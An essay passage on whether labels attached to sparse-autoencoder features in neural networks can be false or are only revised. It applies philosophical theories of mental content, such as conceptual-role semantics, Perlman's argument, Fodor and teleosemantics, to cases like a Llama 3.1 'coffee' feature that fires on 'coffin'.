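# Whether interpretability feature labels can be false or only revised

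## Features, labels and two kinds of misrepresentation

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Its researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activity inside the network. A feature label is a short description, such as "horse" or "French text", that a researcher or a language model attaches to one of these patterns. A single model can yield tens of thousands of features or more, and most people who use the results read the labels and never look at the underlying numbers.

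### What a feature is

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each layer of the network, every token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so trying to work out what each neuron responds to mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

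A popular explanation is superposition: the network encodes more things than it has neurons, and each thing gets its own combination of neurons, so that the combinations overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. But if it is even roughly right, the unit to look for is a direction in the space of activations, which may run across many neurons at once. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector $x$ as a sum of such directions:

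$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on input $x$, and $b$ is a constant offset. For a word in a story about a stable in Normandy, the sum might be 3.1 times a "horse" direction plus 0.8 times a "France" direction plus the offset, with thousands of other features at zero.

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list $f$, the sparse code:

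$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and typically fewer than one in a hundred entries of $f$ stay above zero for a given input. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder's output is the weighted sum from before. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

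$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity by adding up the sizes of the entries in the code, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Barez and colleagues explain that the penalty uses sizes instead of a count of active features because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it to adjust the weights. They also explain that the columns of the decoder usually have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of the code and lengthening the columns to match, without making the code sparser.

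The experimenter chooses $\lambda$ and the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. A larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have no principled way to decide which division is right, and they doubt that there has to be a single right one.

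The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, without reference to horses, France or any other concept. Training therefore produces features with numbers but no names, such as feature 14,711 of some 32,000.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers name a feature after finding it. The standard procedure is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", for which a sensible label is "mathematics". In their second example, the feature activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", so the label should be about spelling mistakes, whatever the subject of the texts.

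A person can label perhaps a hundred features, but autoencoders commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144, so a language model usually does the labelling. The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Researchers then applied the method to autoencoder features.

A feature label can be based on only ten snippets of text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a network that distinguishes AI-written text from human text. For each feature, they sorted documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each document, with a separate band for documents where it was inactive, and drew ten documents across the bands. They cut each document down to a snippet around its most activating token and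 put angle brackets around every token whose activation exceeded a tenth of the feature's overall maximum. They then had a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write a description of at most 20 words. This is more careful than the common practice of showing only the top examples, because the labelling model is also given examples of weak activation.

So a label is an inference from a small sample. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) observes that this sample shows what the feature responds to, but not how the feature influences the model's output. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint in terms of causal inference. A description that predicts when a feature activates is evidence of a correlation, but people tend to read the label as naming the concept that the feature stands for inside the model.

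Kim and colleagues also stress that learned features come without correct descriptions to check labels against. Researchers do score labels by how well they predict activations (see "Stating a label so that it can fail"), but a label that scores well may still not distinguish its feature from neighbouring ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features can share one description.

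### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the item that does the representing, from its content, what the item represents. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river it represents is the content. Williams and colleagues apply the distinction to neural networks. The vehicle is something internal, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, whose function is to encode something external. The content is the external condition that it encodes, which can be an object, a property, a relation or a whole fact.

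Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Iwan Williams, the first author of that paper, collected examples in an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In an influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are parts of the network, "connected by weights", but "dog related features, including heads" are parts of dogs. In a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, features are usually things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but in places they are "directions".

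Papers still define "feature" in different ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space.

Even among definitions on the vehicle side, the choice of definition can settle in advance, without anyone noticing, whether a label could be wrong. For Barez and colleagues, a feature associated with a concept is a structure whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. On that definition, the horse feature cannot turn out to have nothing to do with horses, because a structure unrelated to horses was never the horse feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, a set of directions, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. On their definition,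 researchers can discover that the feature they called "horse" does not track horses.

The second usage is safer here, so below "feature" means the vehicle, a direction that an autoencoder or some other method has found. Its content is what it represents, if anything, and its label is someone's attempt to put that content into words. What gives a feature its particular content is an open question. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and list several candidates: its relation to inputs, to the model's outputs, to the training examples, or to other representations in the same network.

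### Two things that can go wrong

A feature is supposed to represent something about the input, and its label is supposed to describe the feature. Either could fail to do so, and the two failures are quite different.

First, a feature might misrepresent the model's input. In an example adapted from philosophy, an image model has a feature whose content is *horse*, and the feature activates on a dark, grainy photograph of a cow. The network seems to have misrepresented a cow as a horse. If that is a mistake, it is the network's own, and it would be one even if nobody had found or named the feature.

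The other question is whether a label can misrepresent the feature. Ronge and colleagues examined a real case in Llama 3.1, an open language model, where a feature in layer 29 had the machine-written label "references to coffee". It activated on "coffee shop", as it should, but also on "coffin", so it seems to have been responding to the letters "coff". They then suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket", whereas the unmodified model wrote "coffin" immediately. The feature's effect on the output therefore followed the spelling too. If there is a mistake here, it is in the label, because tracking a string of letters is not an error in the network.

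The same model has a feature in layer 18 with nearly the same label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", and this label fit. The feature responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it responded more strongly to words more closely related to coffee. These cases are hand-picked, and Ronge and colleagues do not offer them as a measure of how often labels are wrong, but they show that nearly the same label can fit one feature and not another.

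The two questions are easy to confuse because a single observation can bear on both. Suppose the content of the layer 29 feature were *coffee*. Then the label would be true, and the activation on "coffin" would be a misfire, like the horse feature's activation on the cow. The result with the funeral sentence makes this unlikely, though the activation alone could not have ruled it out. In another, harder example from Ronge and colleagues, a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on the exposure settings of a camera. They leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label describes it badly, or the problem was in how they tried to steer the model with it.

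The questions also differ in where the standard of correctness comes from. A label consists of ordinary words, so English speakers determine what "coffee" covers, independently of the network. Their usage doesn't determine what a feature represents. If a feature represents *horse*, so that responding to a cow is an error, that content presumably comes from the network, its training or its surroundings. False labels therefore seem easier to understand than errors by the features themselves.

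### The puzzle, and why it matters to an auditor

On a conceptual-role theory, a representation gets its meaning from its use in the system, that is, from what produces it and what it leads to. Activating on the cow is then one of the horse feature's uses and helps fix what the feature means. The content becomes something like "horse or cow at night", so activating on the cow no longer counts as a mistake (see "The argument that use leaves no room for error"). Labels face the same problem, because words also have uses. Suppose a team has called the layer 29 feature "the coffee feature" for a year and has applied the phrase to everything the feature did, including activating on coffins. A new colleague changes the label to "words containing 'coff'". The colleague may have discovered that the old label was false. But the team may have only ever used "the coffee feature" to mean whatever this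 feature responds to, in which case the colleague has replaced one concept with another. If use fixes meaning, this second description may fit every relabelling, and then no label was ever wrong.

The two descriptions require different action from someone who relies on labels to check a model. AI-text detectors, for example, already play a part in decisions about student essays and peer reviews. The detectors that Dugan and colleagues built can explain a verdict by listing the features that contributed most, each with its label. Suppose a student contests a verdict, and one of the labels has since changed. If the old label was false, the student received a false reason and somebody should withdraw it. If only the vocabulary has changed, the old reason may still stand, and the student needs it translated into the new vocabulary.

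AI companies also use features to inspect their own models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, that it tried sparse autoencoder features, among other tools, in the alignment assessment, which looks for unwanted behaviour. An auditor doing similar work might search the labels for "deception", find no such feature active and record that result. Months later, researchers give the label "deception" to a feature that was active during the audit. The auditor now needs to know whether the audit missed a deception feature or whether researchers have since changed what they count as one.

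## The argument that use leaves no room for error

The marks that spell "horse" could have meant something else, or nothing at all, so something other than the marks must give them their meaning. Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Conceptual-role theories extend this idea to the states inside a mind or a machine. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, defines the meaning of a representation as its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes possible uses as well as actual ones, so a state's meaning also depends on what the state would have led to if the inputs had been different.

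### Sellars, Harman and Block

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits Wilfrid Sellars with the first unmistakable version of the theory, which he centred on inference. A thermostat responds to temperature, but few people would say it has the concept of heat. Someone with the concept *red* can pick out red things and can also infer that they are coloured and not blue. On a theory like Sellars's, these inferences help determine what the concept is, as do the steps from perception into language and from language into action.

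Gilbert Harman and Ned Block disagree about how far a representation's role extends. In a passage included in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman counts relations to things in the world, so the role of a horse representation includes the horses that set it off. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) prefers roles that "stop at the skin" and leaves the link with actual horses to a second component of meaning.

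Conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that bear on inference, decisions and the like. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the effects connected with human dining. It is still unclear which inferences to count. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, they may have different concepts of a tiger, or the same concept and different beliefs about tigers. Block says the crucial question for the theory is when two roles are the same, and leaves it open.

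### Applying the theory to language models

Critics of language models have argued that a system trained only on text can't mean anything, since nothing connects its words to objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answer them with conceptual-role theory, using the postage stamp as one example. A country could have glass stamps, microscopic stamps, or stamps that exist only online, and nobody who knows the term has thought of every such case. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the post will deliver the letter. A model that has learned how stamps, letters, payment and delivery are related has therefore acquired part of the concept, and reference to physical stamps is only one optional aspect of the role. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, still lists this among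 the main replies to sceptics.

Piantadosi and Hill's version of conceptual-role theory bears directly on features because it concerns internal states. They argue that researchers can't determine meaning from a model's architecture, training data and objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner caution in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that conceptual-role theory has traditionally also required sensitivity to inferential and compositional relations between concepts. A direction that activates on pictures of horses and does little else may not have enough of a role to count as a concept.

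Other writers start from Robert Brandom, whose version of the theory, inferentialism, ties meaning to the inferences that speakers ought to make, whether or not they make them. Havlík suggested in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) that inferential role could be a basis for meaning in language models, and Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, develop the idea for the transformer architecture that these models use. The difficulty is explaining where the "ought" comes from. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) proposes that models generate candidate moves and humans determine their standing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025)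 goes further and denies that a model's "and" means anything, even if the model uses the word exactly as logic requires.

These disputes are mostly about the words a model outputs. Speakers correct one another's words and may correct a chatbot's, but they don't ordinarily correct a model's internal features, so it isn't obvious how norms that come from human speakers would apply to features. The versions of the theory relevant to features are the naturalistic ones, on which meaning depends on what the system does or would do, and Mark Perlman's argument is directed against these versions.

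### Perlman's argument

Perlman presented the argument in *Conceptual Flux* (1994), a doctoral dissertation. It can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of a representation is a function of its use.
2. If every use counts towards fixing the meaning, no use can be a misuse.
3. Any rule that exempts some uses is inconsistent, or else it is arbitrary and assumes what it should explain.
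4. So every use counts, and no representation ever misrepresents anything.

The conclusion covers every naturalistic theory of content, which is any theory that explains content by causes, dispositions and similar facts without taking meaning or correctness for granted. Perlman grants that some theories leave room for error, but thinks they do so by bringing in a non-naturalistic source of meaning.

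Premise 1 covers more than conceptual role theories. *Cognitive Science and the Failure to Allow for Error and Misrepresentation* (Perlman 2000) also includes theories that base content on what causes a state, what information it carries or what it is adapted to do. Perlman calls these "disguised use theories" because they too derive meaning from use and only restrict which uses determine it.

Premise 2 looks true by definition. Misusing a concept means applying it to something outside its meaning, and if every application helps to set the boundary of that meaning, no application falls outside it. An example that Block takes from Saul Kripke shows how hard this reasoning is to resist. Someone answers 5 to the sum 57 + 65. They may mean addition and have made a mistake, or they may mean a function that agrees with addition everywhere except at 57 and 65, where its value is 5, in which case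 the same answer is correct.

One can still resist premise 2. A straight line fitted to a scatter of points takes every point into account, but it may pass through none of them. Content could similarly depend on all the uses of a representation by being the simplest category that fits most of them, and the uses that don't fit would be errors. But then the theorist has to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity, and a different trade-off would put the misfits inside the category. Perlman could fairly reply that choosing the trade-off amounts to adopting a rule for exempting uses, which moves the dispute to premise 3.

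Most opponents reject premise 3. A conceptual-role theorist can count only some uses, and Block lists several ways to select them. The theorist might count only inferences that hold in virtue of meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "male", or only those that thinkers find compelling without further reasons, or only the regularities in use that explain all the others. The theorist might also idealise. The law of free fall leaves out friction, and a law connecting horses with a horse representation might likewise leave out darkness, haste and fog.

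Physicists can describe friction without mentioning the law of free fall. A theorist of content who proposes an exempting rule must likewise describe the interfering conditions without resorting to "whatever leads to mistakes". Whether poor light interferes depends on what the state represents, even though a light meter can measure it. For a representation of animals at night, darkness is the normal condition and midday sun would interfere. A theorist who excludes the dark photograph of the cow because it is dark has already assumed that the feature represents horses in general. Robert Cummins similarly concludes in *Covariance II*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation*, that there is no thoroughly naturalistic way to spell out the ideal conditions.

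This is a strong objection to one rule, but premise 3 covers all of them. Perlman defends the premise by rejecting each known family of theory, so the defense succeeds only if the list is complete and the rejections are sound. The section "Theories that let only some uses fix meaning" discusses two-factor theories and teleosemantics, the best-known attempts to restrict which uses count.

### Kangaroos and wallabies

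An older puzzle, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem, illustrates the argument with a single representation. Cash's thesis on how neural networks might represent things, *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, explains the puzzle using the example of a woman called Diedre. Her teachers have trained her so that an internal state, her kangaroo representation, becomes active when a kangaroo is present and stays inactive otherwise. One day she sees a wallaby, and the same state becomes active.

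Under what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, a representation stands for whatever can activate it. Wallabies can activate Diedre's representation, so its content is "kangaroo or wallaby". Most people would say that she has mistaken a wallaby for a kangaroo, but under this theory she has made no mistake, because the animal in front of her is a kangaroo or a wallaby. The same goes for anything else that activates the representation.

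A natural reply is that wallabies don't activate the state reliably enough to count. Cummins has two answers. First, any cause is reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail, since the wallaby would have the same effect whenever those exact circumstances recurred. Second, some mistakes are systematic, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. Both answers are stronger for a neural network than for Diedre. An image model with fixed weights processes the same dark photograph of a cow the same way each time, so the photograph reliably activates the horse feature.

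*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) brings the problem to machine learning with a case much like the cow's, in which a horse in poor light activates a dog representation. Unlike Diedre's story, the paper also considers the several other causes between a dog and the state it activates, including the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina. A state that correlates with dogs also correlates with those causes. Similarly, an image model's horse feature may correlate with horses, horse-like outlines and a particular texture of brown pixels all at once. Landau and Keren conclude that correlation alone can't determine what a state represents.

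A conceptual-role theory also includes what the state leads to, but this alone doesn't remove the difficulty. If the image model outputs "horse" for the photograph of the cow, that output is one more use of the feature, and the theorist still needs a reason to call it a misuse.

### Why a learning period doesn't help

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a representation gets its content only during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that kangaroos, and nothing else, activate it. On his view, a wallaby that activates it after that period doesn't change its content, so the activation can be an error.

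Fodor's objection, as Cash reconstructs it, is that causal laws cover what would have happened as well as what did. The law of gravity applies even to a stone that nobody drops, because it would have fallen if someone had let it go. Similarly, if a wallaby activates Diedre's state after the lessons, then a wallaby would have activated it during the lessons, had the teacher brought one in. The teacher happened not to, but nothing in Diedre distinguished kangaroos from wallabies at the time. The lessons therefore connected the state with kangaroos or wallabies, and with anything else that could later activate it.

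Cash reports that Kim Sterelny doubts this, because no physical device would be reliable if the mere possibility of failure made a connection unreliable. Cash also finds it odd that Diedre's state should be partly about an animal she has never met, and considers a milder theory, on which a representation stands only for the things that have activated it so far. A conceptual-role theorist who follows Block can't adopt that theory, because Block's definition explicitly includes uses that never took place. Such a theorist has to count the wallaby that the teacher never showed.

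A weaker part of the objection is its assumption that Diedre's state would have responded during the lessons as it does now. Learning changes the learner, so a wallaby in week two might not have activated the state. Or it might have activated the state and led the teacher to correct Diedre, after which wallabies would no longer activate it. We can only guess what would have happened with Diedre, but researchers who saved copies of a neural network's weights during training can show each copy the photograph of the cow and see when the response first appears. However, the last copy is the finished network, which does respond to the cow. The test could therefore at most give a reason to count early training and ignore late training, and that choice would itself need a justification.

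A bigger obstacle for features is that they have no teacher. Somebody decided that Diedre's lessons would be about kangaroos, but no one decides that a particular direction in a language model will represent horses, or trains the autoencoder to find horses. To say that training on horses determined the content of the horse feature, a researcher would first have to identify which part of the training was the lesson about horses, and the obvious way to do that is by the feature's content, which the lesson was supposed to determine.

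### "Representation #7934"

Cash thinks part of the trouble comes from the name. Once we call Diedre's state "kangaroo", it seems that the state should represent kangaroos and nothing else, and the only question left is how it does so. If the philosopher had called it "representation #7934", the job would have been to find out what content it has.

Until somebody labels a feature, interpretability researchers are in the position Cash recommends. A researcher who sees the unlabeled feature 14,711 activate on a cow learns something about that feature. Once a colleague labels it "horse", the same activation looks like a mistake by the network.

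Cash's second complaint is about describing what a state represents as a list joined by "or". Suppose that Diedre's teachers had shown her only kangaroos and walruses. Kangaroos hop on their back legs and walruses don't, and this difference may be all that her state has come to represent. Wallabies, rabbits and frogs would then activate it correctly. The description "a beast that hops on its back legs" covers the known cases and predicts new ones, whereas the list "kangaroo or wallaby or rabbit or frog" would never be complete.

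The layer 29 feature in Llama 3.1 that Ronge and colleagues examined fits this pattern. Its content could be described as "coffee or coffin or ...", but "words containing 'coff'" is shorter and yields a testable prediction about "coffers". The horse feature may be different. If no single description covers horses and dark cows while excluding cows in daylight, the disjunction is the best anyone can do. On Perlman's premises, nothing guarantees that a representation's content is tidy, so the disjunction's awkwardness is not a sign that the cow was an error, though many people would take it as one.

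A better description doesn't bring back the possibility of error either. Suppose Diedre's state represents hopping beasts, and one evening a deer leaping a fence activates it. As with the wallaby, either the activation is a mistake, and the theorist has to explain why that use doesn't count, or the content was broader than hopping beasts.

### What follows for labels

Cummins sums up the crude causal theory in a sentence that applies almost word for word to interpretability: "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." Any reason to think that a dog representation misrepresents a cat is a better reason to think that someone described its content wrongly. Cummins meant this as a criticism, because it implies that the representation itself can never be wrong. There is still an error, but the person who described the content made it.

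For a labelled feature, the person who described it is the labeller. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the feature, and $L$ the set of inputs that fit the label. If the content of the feature is everything that activates it, a label that is meant to give the content is true only when the two sets match:

$$A = L$$

Suppose the horse feature activates on 1,000 photographs in a test set, 940 of horses and 60 of cows in the dark. A theorist who thinks misrepresentation is possible can say that the feature represents horses and misrepresents the 60 cows as horses, and that the label "horse" is true. On Perlman's premises, the feature misrepresents nothing, because its content includes the 60 cows. The label "horse" is then false because it leaves them out.

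Denying that features can err therefore makes false labels more common. If features can misfire, a label can be true despite some exceptions, but otherwise a single exception refutes it, and short labels nearly always have exceptions. The number of exceptions depends partly on what counts as activation. Dugan and colleagues marked only tokens above a tenth of a feature's maximum, and a lower threshold can only add to the set $A$. Under conceptual-role theories proper, a label would be even harder to get right, because it would have to fit the feature's effects as well as its triggers. If Piantadosi and Hill are right about postage stamps, the content also involves relations to many other states, and a twenty-word label could describe at most a small part of that content.

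A defender of the label can answer that an incomplete description isn't a false one. "Horse" might only mean that horses are among the things that activate the feature, and then activation on cows doesn't refute it. This answer works, but it makes the label very hard to refute, since "horse" would be equally true of a feature that activates on every animal. People who search a database for a "deception" feature expect the label to mean more than that. Nobody can say whether a label is false until it is clear what the label asserts (see "Stating a label so that it can fail").

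The labeller could also write a longer label. "Horse, or cow in the dark" is true of the 1,000 photographs. But the feature may also activate on a camel at dusk in the next batch, which would make the longer label false too. If the labeller keeps adding clauses, the label becomes a list of past activations, which is unnecessary because they are already on record.

### From false labels to labels that are only revised

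So far the argument supports the view that labels can be wrong, as long as "horse" keeps its ordinary meaning. To conclude that labels are never wrong and only ever replaced, one has to apply the theory to the concepts of the person who wrote the label as well.

The argument's second application is to the labeller's concept of a horse. That concept is also a representation, so its content is everything the labeller applies it to. The feature activates on dark cows, so by calling it a horse feature, the labeller treated those activations as falling under "horse". That use helps fix what the labeller means by "horse", so the feature did match the label in the labeller's sense. On this argument, a colleague who later relabels the feature "large four-legged animal" is using a different concept, not correcting an error. Perlman's own positive account treats apparent errors this way, and "Deciding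 whether a relabelling corrects an error or changes the concept" returns to it.

Someone who accepts all of Perlman's premises can't easily avoid this step, because the argument is about naturalistic content in general and was originally about human concepts. It would be strange to hold that a network can't misapply its features but the people who study it can misapply their words, unless something makes words different. A follower of Brandom could say that words are different because speakers hold one another to standards for the use of "horse", and no one does the same for feature 14,711. Combining this view with Perlman's would mean that labels are often wrong even though features never are.

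The second application also assumes that the labeller knew about the dark cows, or would have gone on saying "horse" after seeing them, and this is often untrue. A labeller who has seen ten snippets has usually seen no such case, and many would withdraw the label if they saw one. Block notes that some philosophers use this disposition to correct oneself to distinguish errors from correct uses. Others reply that two people could have all the same dispositions and still mean different things. Perlman would presumably count the willingness to withdraw a label as one more use, with no more authority than the rest. But a labeller who would drop "coffee" on seeing "coffin" was not using the word to cover coffins, and only someone already committed to the theory would describe the change as a new concept.

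Most labellers are now language models, so it is unclear whose concept the second application is about. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of a feature once and has no habit of using it afterwards. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the model may have its own concept of coffee, formed by a vast amount of text in which coffee is a drink, and one label for one feature would hardly change that concept. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that the model's words mean nothing in themselves. If that is right, the label gets its meaning from the people who read it. Either way, "coffee" has roughly its ordinary meaning, so the label on the layer 29 feature was false.

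The case is less clear for the team that has said "the coffee feature" for a year. If its members knew about the coffins all along, the phrase may have been only a nickname. But an auditor who wasn't part of those conversations and finds "coffee" in the database will take the label literally.

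## Theories that let only some uses fix meaning

Philosophers have proposed several rules for excluding some uses from fixing meaning, and one good rule would refute Perlman's conclusion. Each rule has to distinguish the horse feature's 940 activations on horses from its 60 activations on cows in the dark, without assuming that the feature means *horse*.

### Internal role plus reference

Block divides meaning into two components. Narrow meaning is inside the head and helps explain what people do. Wide meaning depends on which things in the world their thoughts refer to. Block imagines a teenager on Earth and her exact duplicate on a distant planet, both of whom think "Michael Jackson struts". The thought has the same effect on whether each buys tickets. But each planet has its own Michael Jackson, and if only the one on Earth can strut, the teenager on Earth is right and her duplicate is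 wrong, even though nothing in their heads accounts for the difference.

A two-factor theory combines internal role with reference. It seems to allow for error, because reference can exclude something that the role includes. The horse feature's role includes activating on dark cows and making the network answer "horse". If the feature nevertheless refers only to horses, it misrepresents the 60 cows as horses.

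Perlman objects that when role and reference give a feature different meanings, we can't choose between them without assuming the answer. The feature means "horse or cow at night" according to its role, but "horse" according to its reference. Calling its responses to cows errors assumes that reference decides the meaning. A theorist could equally let role decide, and say that the responses are correct and somebody has misjudged what the feature refers to.

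Block's paper suggests a reply. The word "I" has the same narrow meaning for everyone, but it refers to a different person depending on who is speaking. On Block's account, narrow meaning in general determines which referent goes with which context. If so, role doesn't offer a category that competes with reference, since it only yields a referent once the surroundings are given. This answers the charge of a tie, but it leaves open the original question of what in the network's surroundings makes the feature refer to horses and not to horses and dark cows. The two-factor theory needs a separate theory of reference to answer it.

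### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor offered such a theory in 1987 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, refined it in 1990. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain it with zebras. Zebras make people think "zebra", and so do cleverly painted mules. If zebras had never made anyone think "zebra", painted mules wouldn't either. But someone who learned to spot the paint would still recognise zebras. On Fodor's theory, this one-way dependence makes the thought about zebras, so applying it to a mule is a mistake.

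The rule doesn't mention normal conditions or good light, so it avoids the objection that defeated the appeal to ideal conditions. Researchers could also apply it experimentally by retraining two copies of the image model, one until horses no longer activate the feature and the other until dark cows no longer do. If dark cows also stop activating the feature in the first copy, but horses still activate it in the second, the cow activations depend on the horse activations and count as errors.

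But the result may depend on how the researchers retrain the feature. They could stop it from responding to horses by weakening its response to manes, and cows in the dark might still activate it because no mane is visible in the dark anyway. Or they could weaken its response to four-legged outlines, which would stop it from responding to both. A defender of Fodor could specify the smallest change that stops the response to horses. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on how the feature responds to other images, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one measure of size over the other.

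A worse difficulty for Fodor's rule is that a horse affects the model only through the pixels of a photograph. With the weights fixed, those pixels determine the feature's activation, so horses activate the feature only by producing a pattern in $P$, the set of pixel patterns that activate it. If every horse were dyed green, horses might stop activating the feature, but the patterns in $P$ would still activate it. Fodor's rule therefore implies that the feature represents $P$, and that activating on a dark cow that produces one of these patterns is not an error. A defender can answer that $P$ is an enormous collection of patterns with nothing in common except their effect on the feature, and that no sensible theory would count such a collection as what the feature represents. That answer is plausible for a feature that responds to horses from every angle, in paintings as well as photographs,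 but much less plausible for one that responds to a particular brown texture, because the patterns in $P$ can then be described briefly without mentioning the feature.

Fodor also has to say which activations are attempts to identify something. A person reading about a saddle can think of a horse without making a mistake. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, objects that Fodor confines error to "labelling contexts" without making clear what those are, and that he explains them through the notion of applying a symbol, which is part of what the theory was supposed to explain. The same problem arises with language models. A horse feature that activates on "saddle" may be helping the model predict the next sentence. We can't call the activation an error until we decide whether it classifies the saddle as a horse or helps predict a mention of one.

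### Functions that come from selection

A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A function is thus a standard that a thing can fail to meet, and teleosemantics uses functions to explain error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its defenders usually hold that a thing's function is whatever natural selection, or a similar process, favoured things of its kind for doing. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

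On these theories, a use helps to fix what an internal state represents only if uses of that sort explain why the state is there. The state can therefore often be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that an animal's internal state may often signal a predator when there is none, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator. The state can still have the function of detecting predators.

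The main versions differ over which part of the history counts. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state. A frog's snapping helped its ancestors only when there was something to eat, so the state that triggers the snapping represents food. Karen Neander looks at what the state responds to. Goldstein and Levinstein report her example of the toad, which has a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state caught more flies, but for Neander it represents those objects, not flies. If a toad snaps at a moving scrap of cardboard, its perceptual state is wrong on Millikan's version and right on Neander's.

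The two versions also disagree about the cow. Suppose that later layers use the horse feature to produce the answer "horse", and that training preserved this use because a horse was usually present. On Millikan's version, the feature represents horses and misrepresents the dark cow. On Neander's, it may represent only the visible pattern that training made it respond to, such as a large four-legged outline with a long head. If the cow has that outline in the dark, the feature is correct, and the network makes its mistake later, when it goes from the outline to the answer "horse". The label "horse" is then false because the feature represents the outline, not horses.

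Nicholas Shea's version relies less on evolution. As Landau and Keren describe it, functions can also come from learning, design, or any process that stabilises successful behaviour. Shea also requires the system to exploit the information a state carries. A direction that correlates perfectly with horses represents nothing if no later layer uses the correlation. On this version, the feature's activation on the cow is an error if its correlation with horses explains how the network succeeds at its task and its correlation with dark cows doesn't.

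*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that selection can fix a state's content only where something already uses the state in an organised way, so teleosemantics can't explain how representation first arises. Someone judging a label can largely set this objection aside, because the label's reader needs to know what a feature represents in a network that already works. Experiments can investigate whether later layers use the feature (see "Error judged by a network's own causal structure").

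### Whether gradient descent gives functions to features

A neural network has no ancestors in the biological sense. It has training, which usually works by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, a program calculates the loss $L$, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs were, and adjusts every weight $w$ in the direction that would have reduced it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

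The fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that gradient descent is enough like natural selection to confer functions, because weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but see no reason for this to matter to teleosemantics, since both processes create a difference between normal and abnormal performance.

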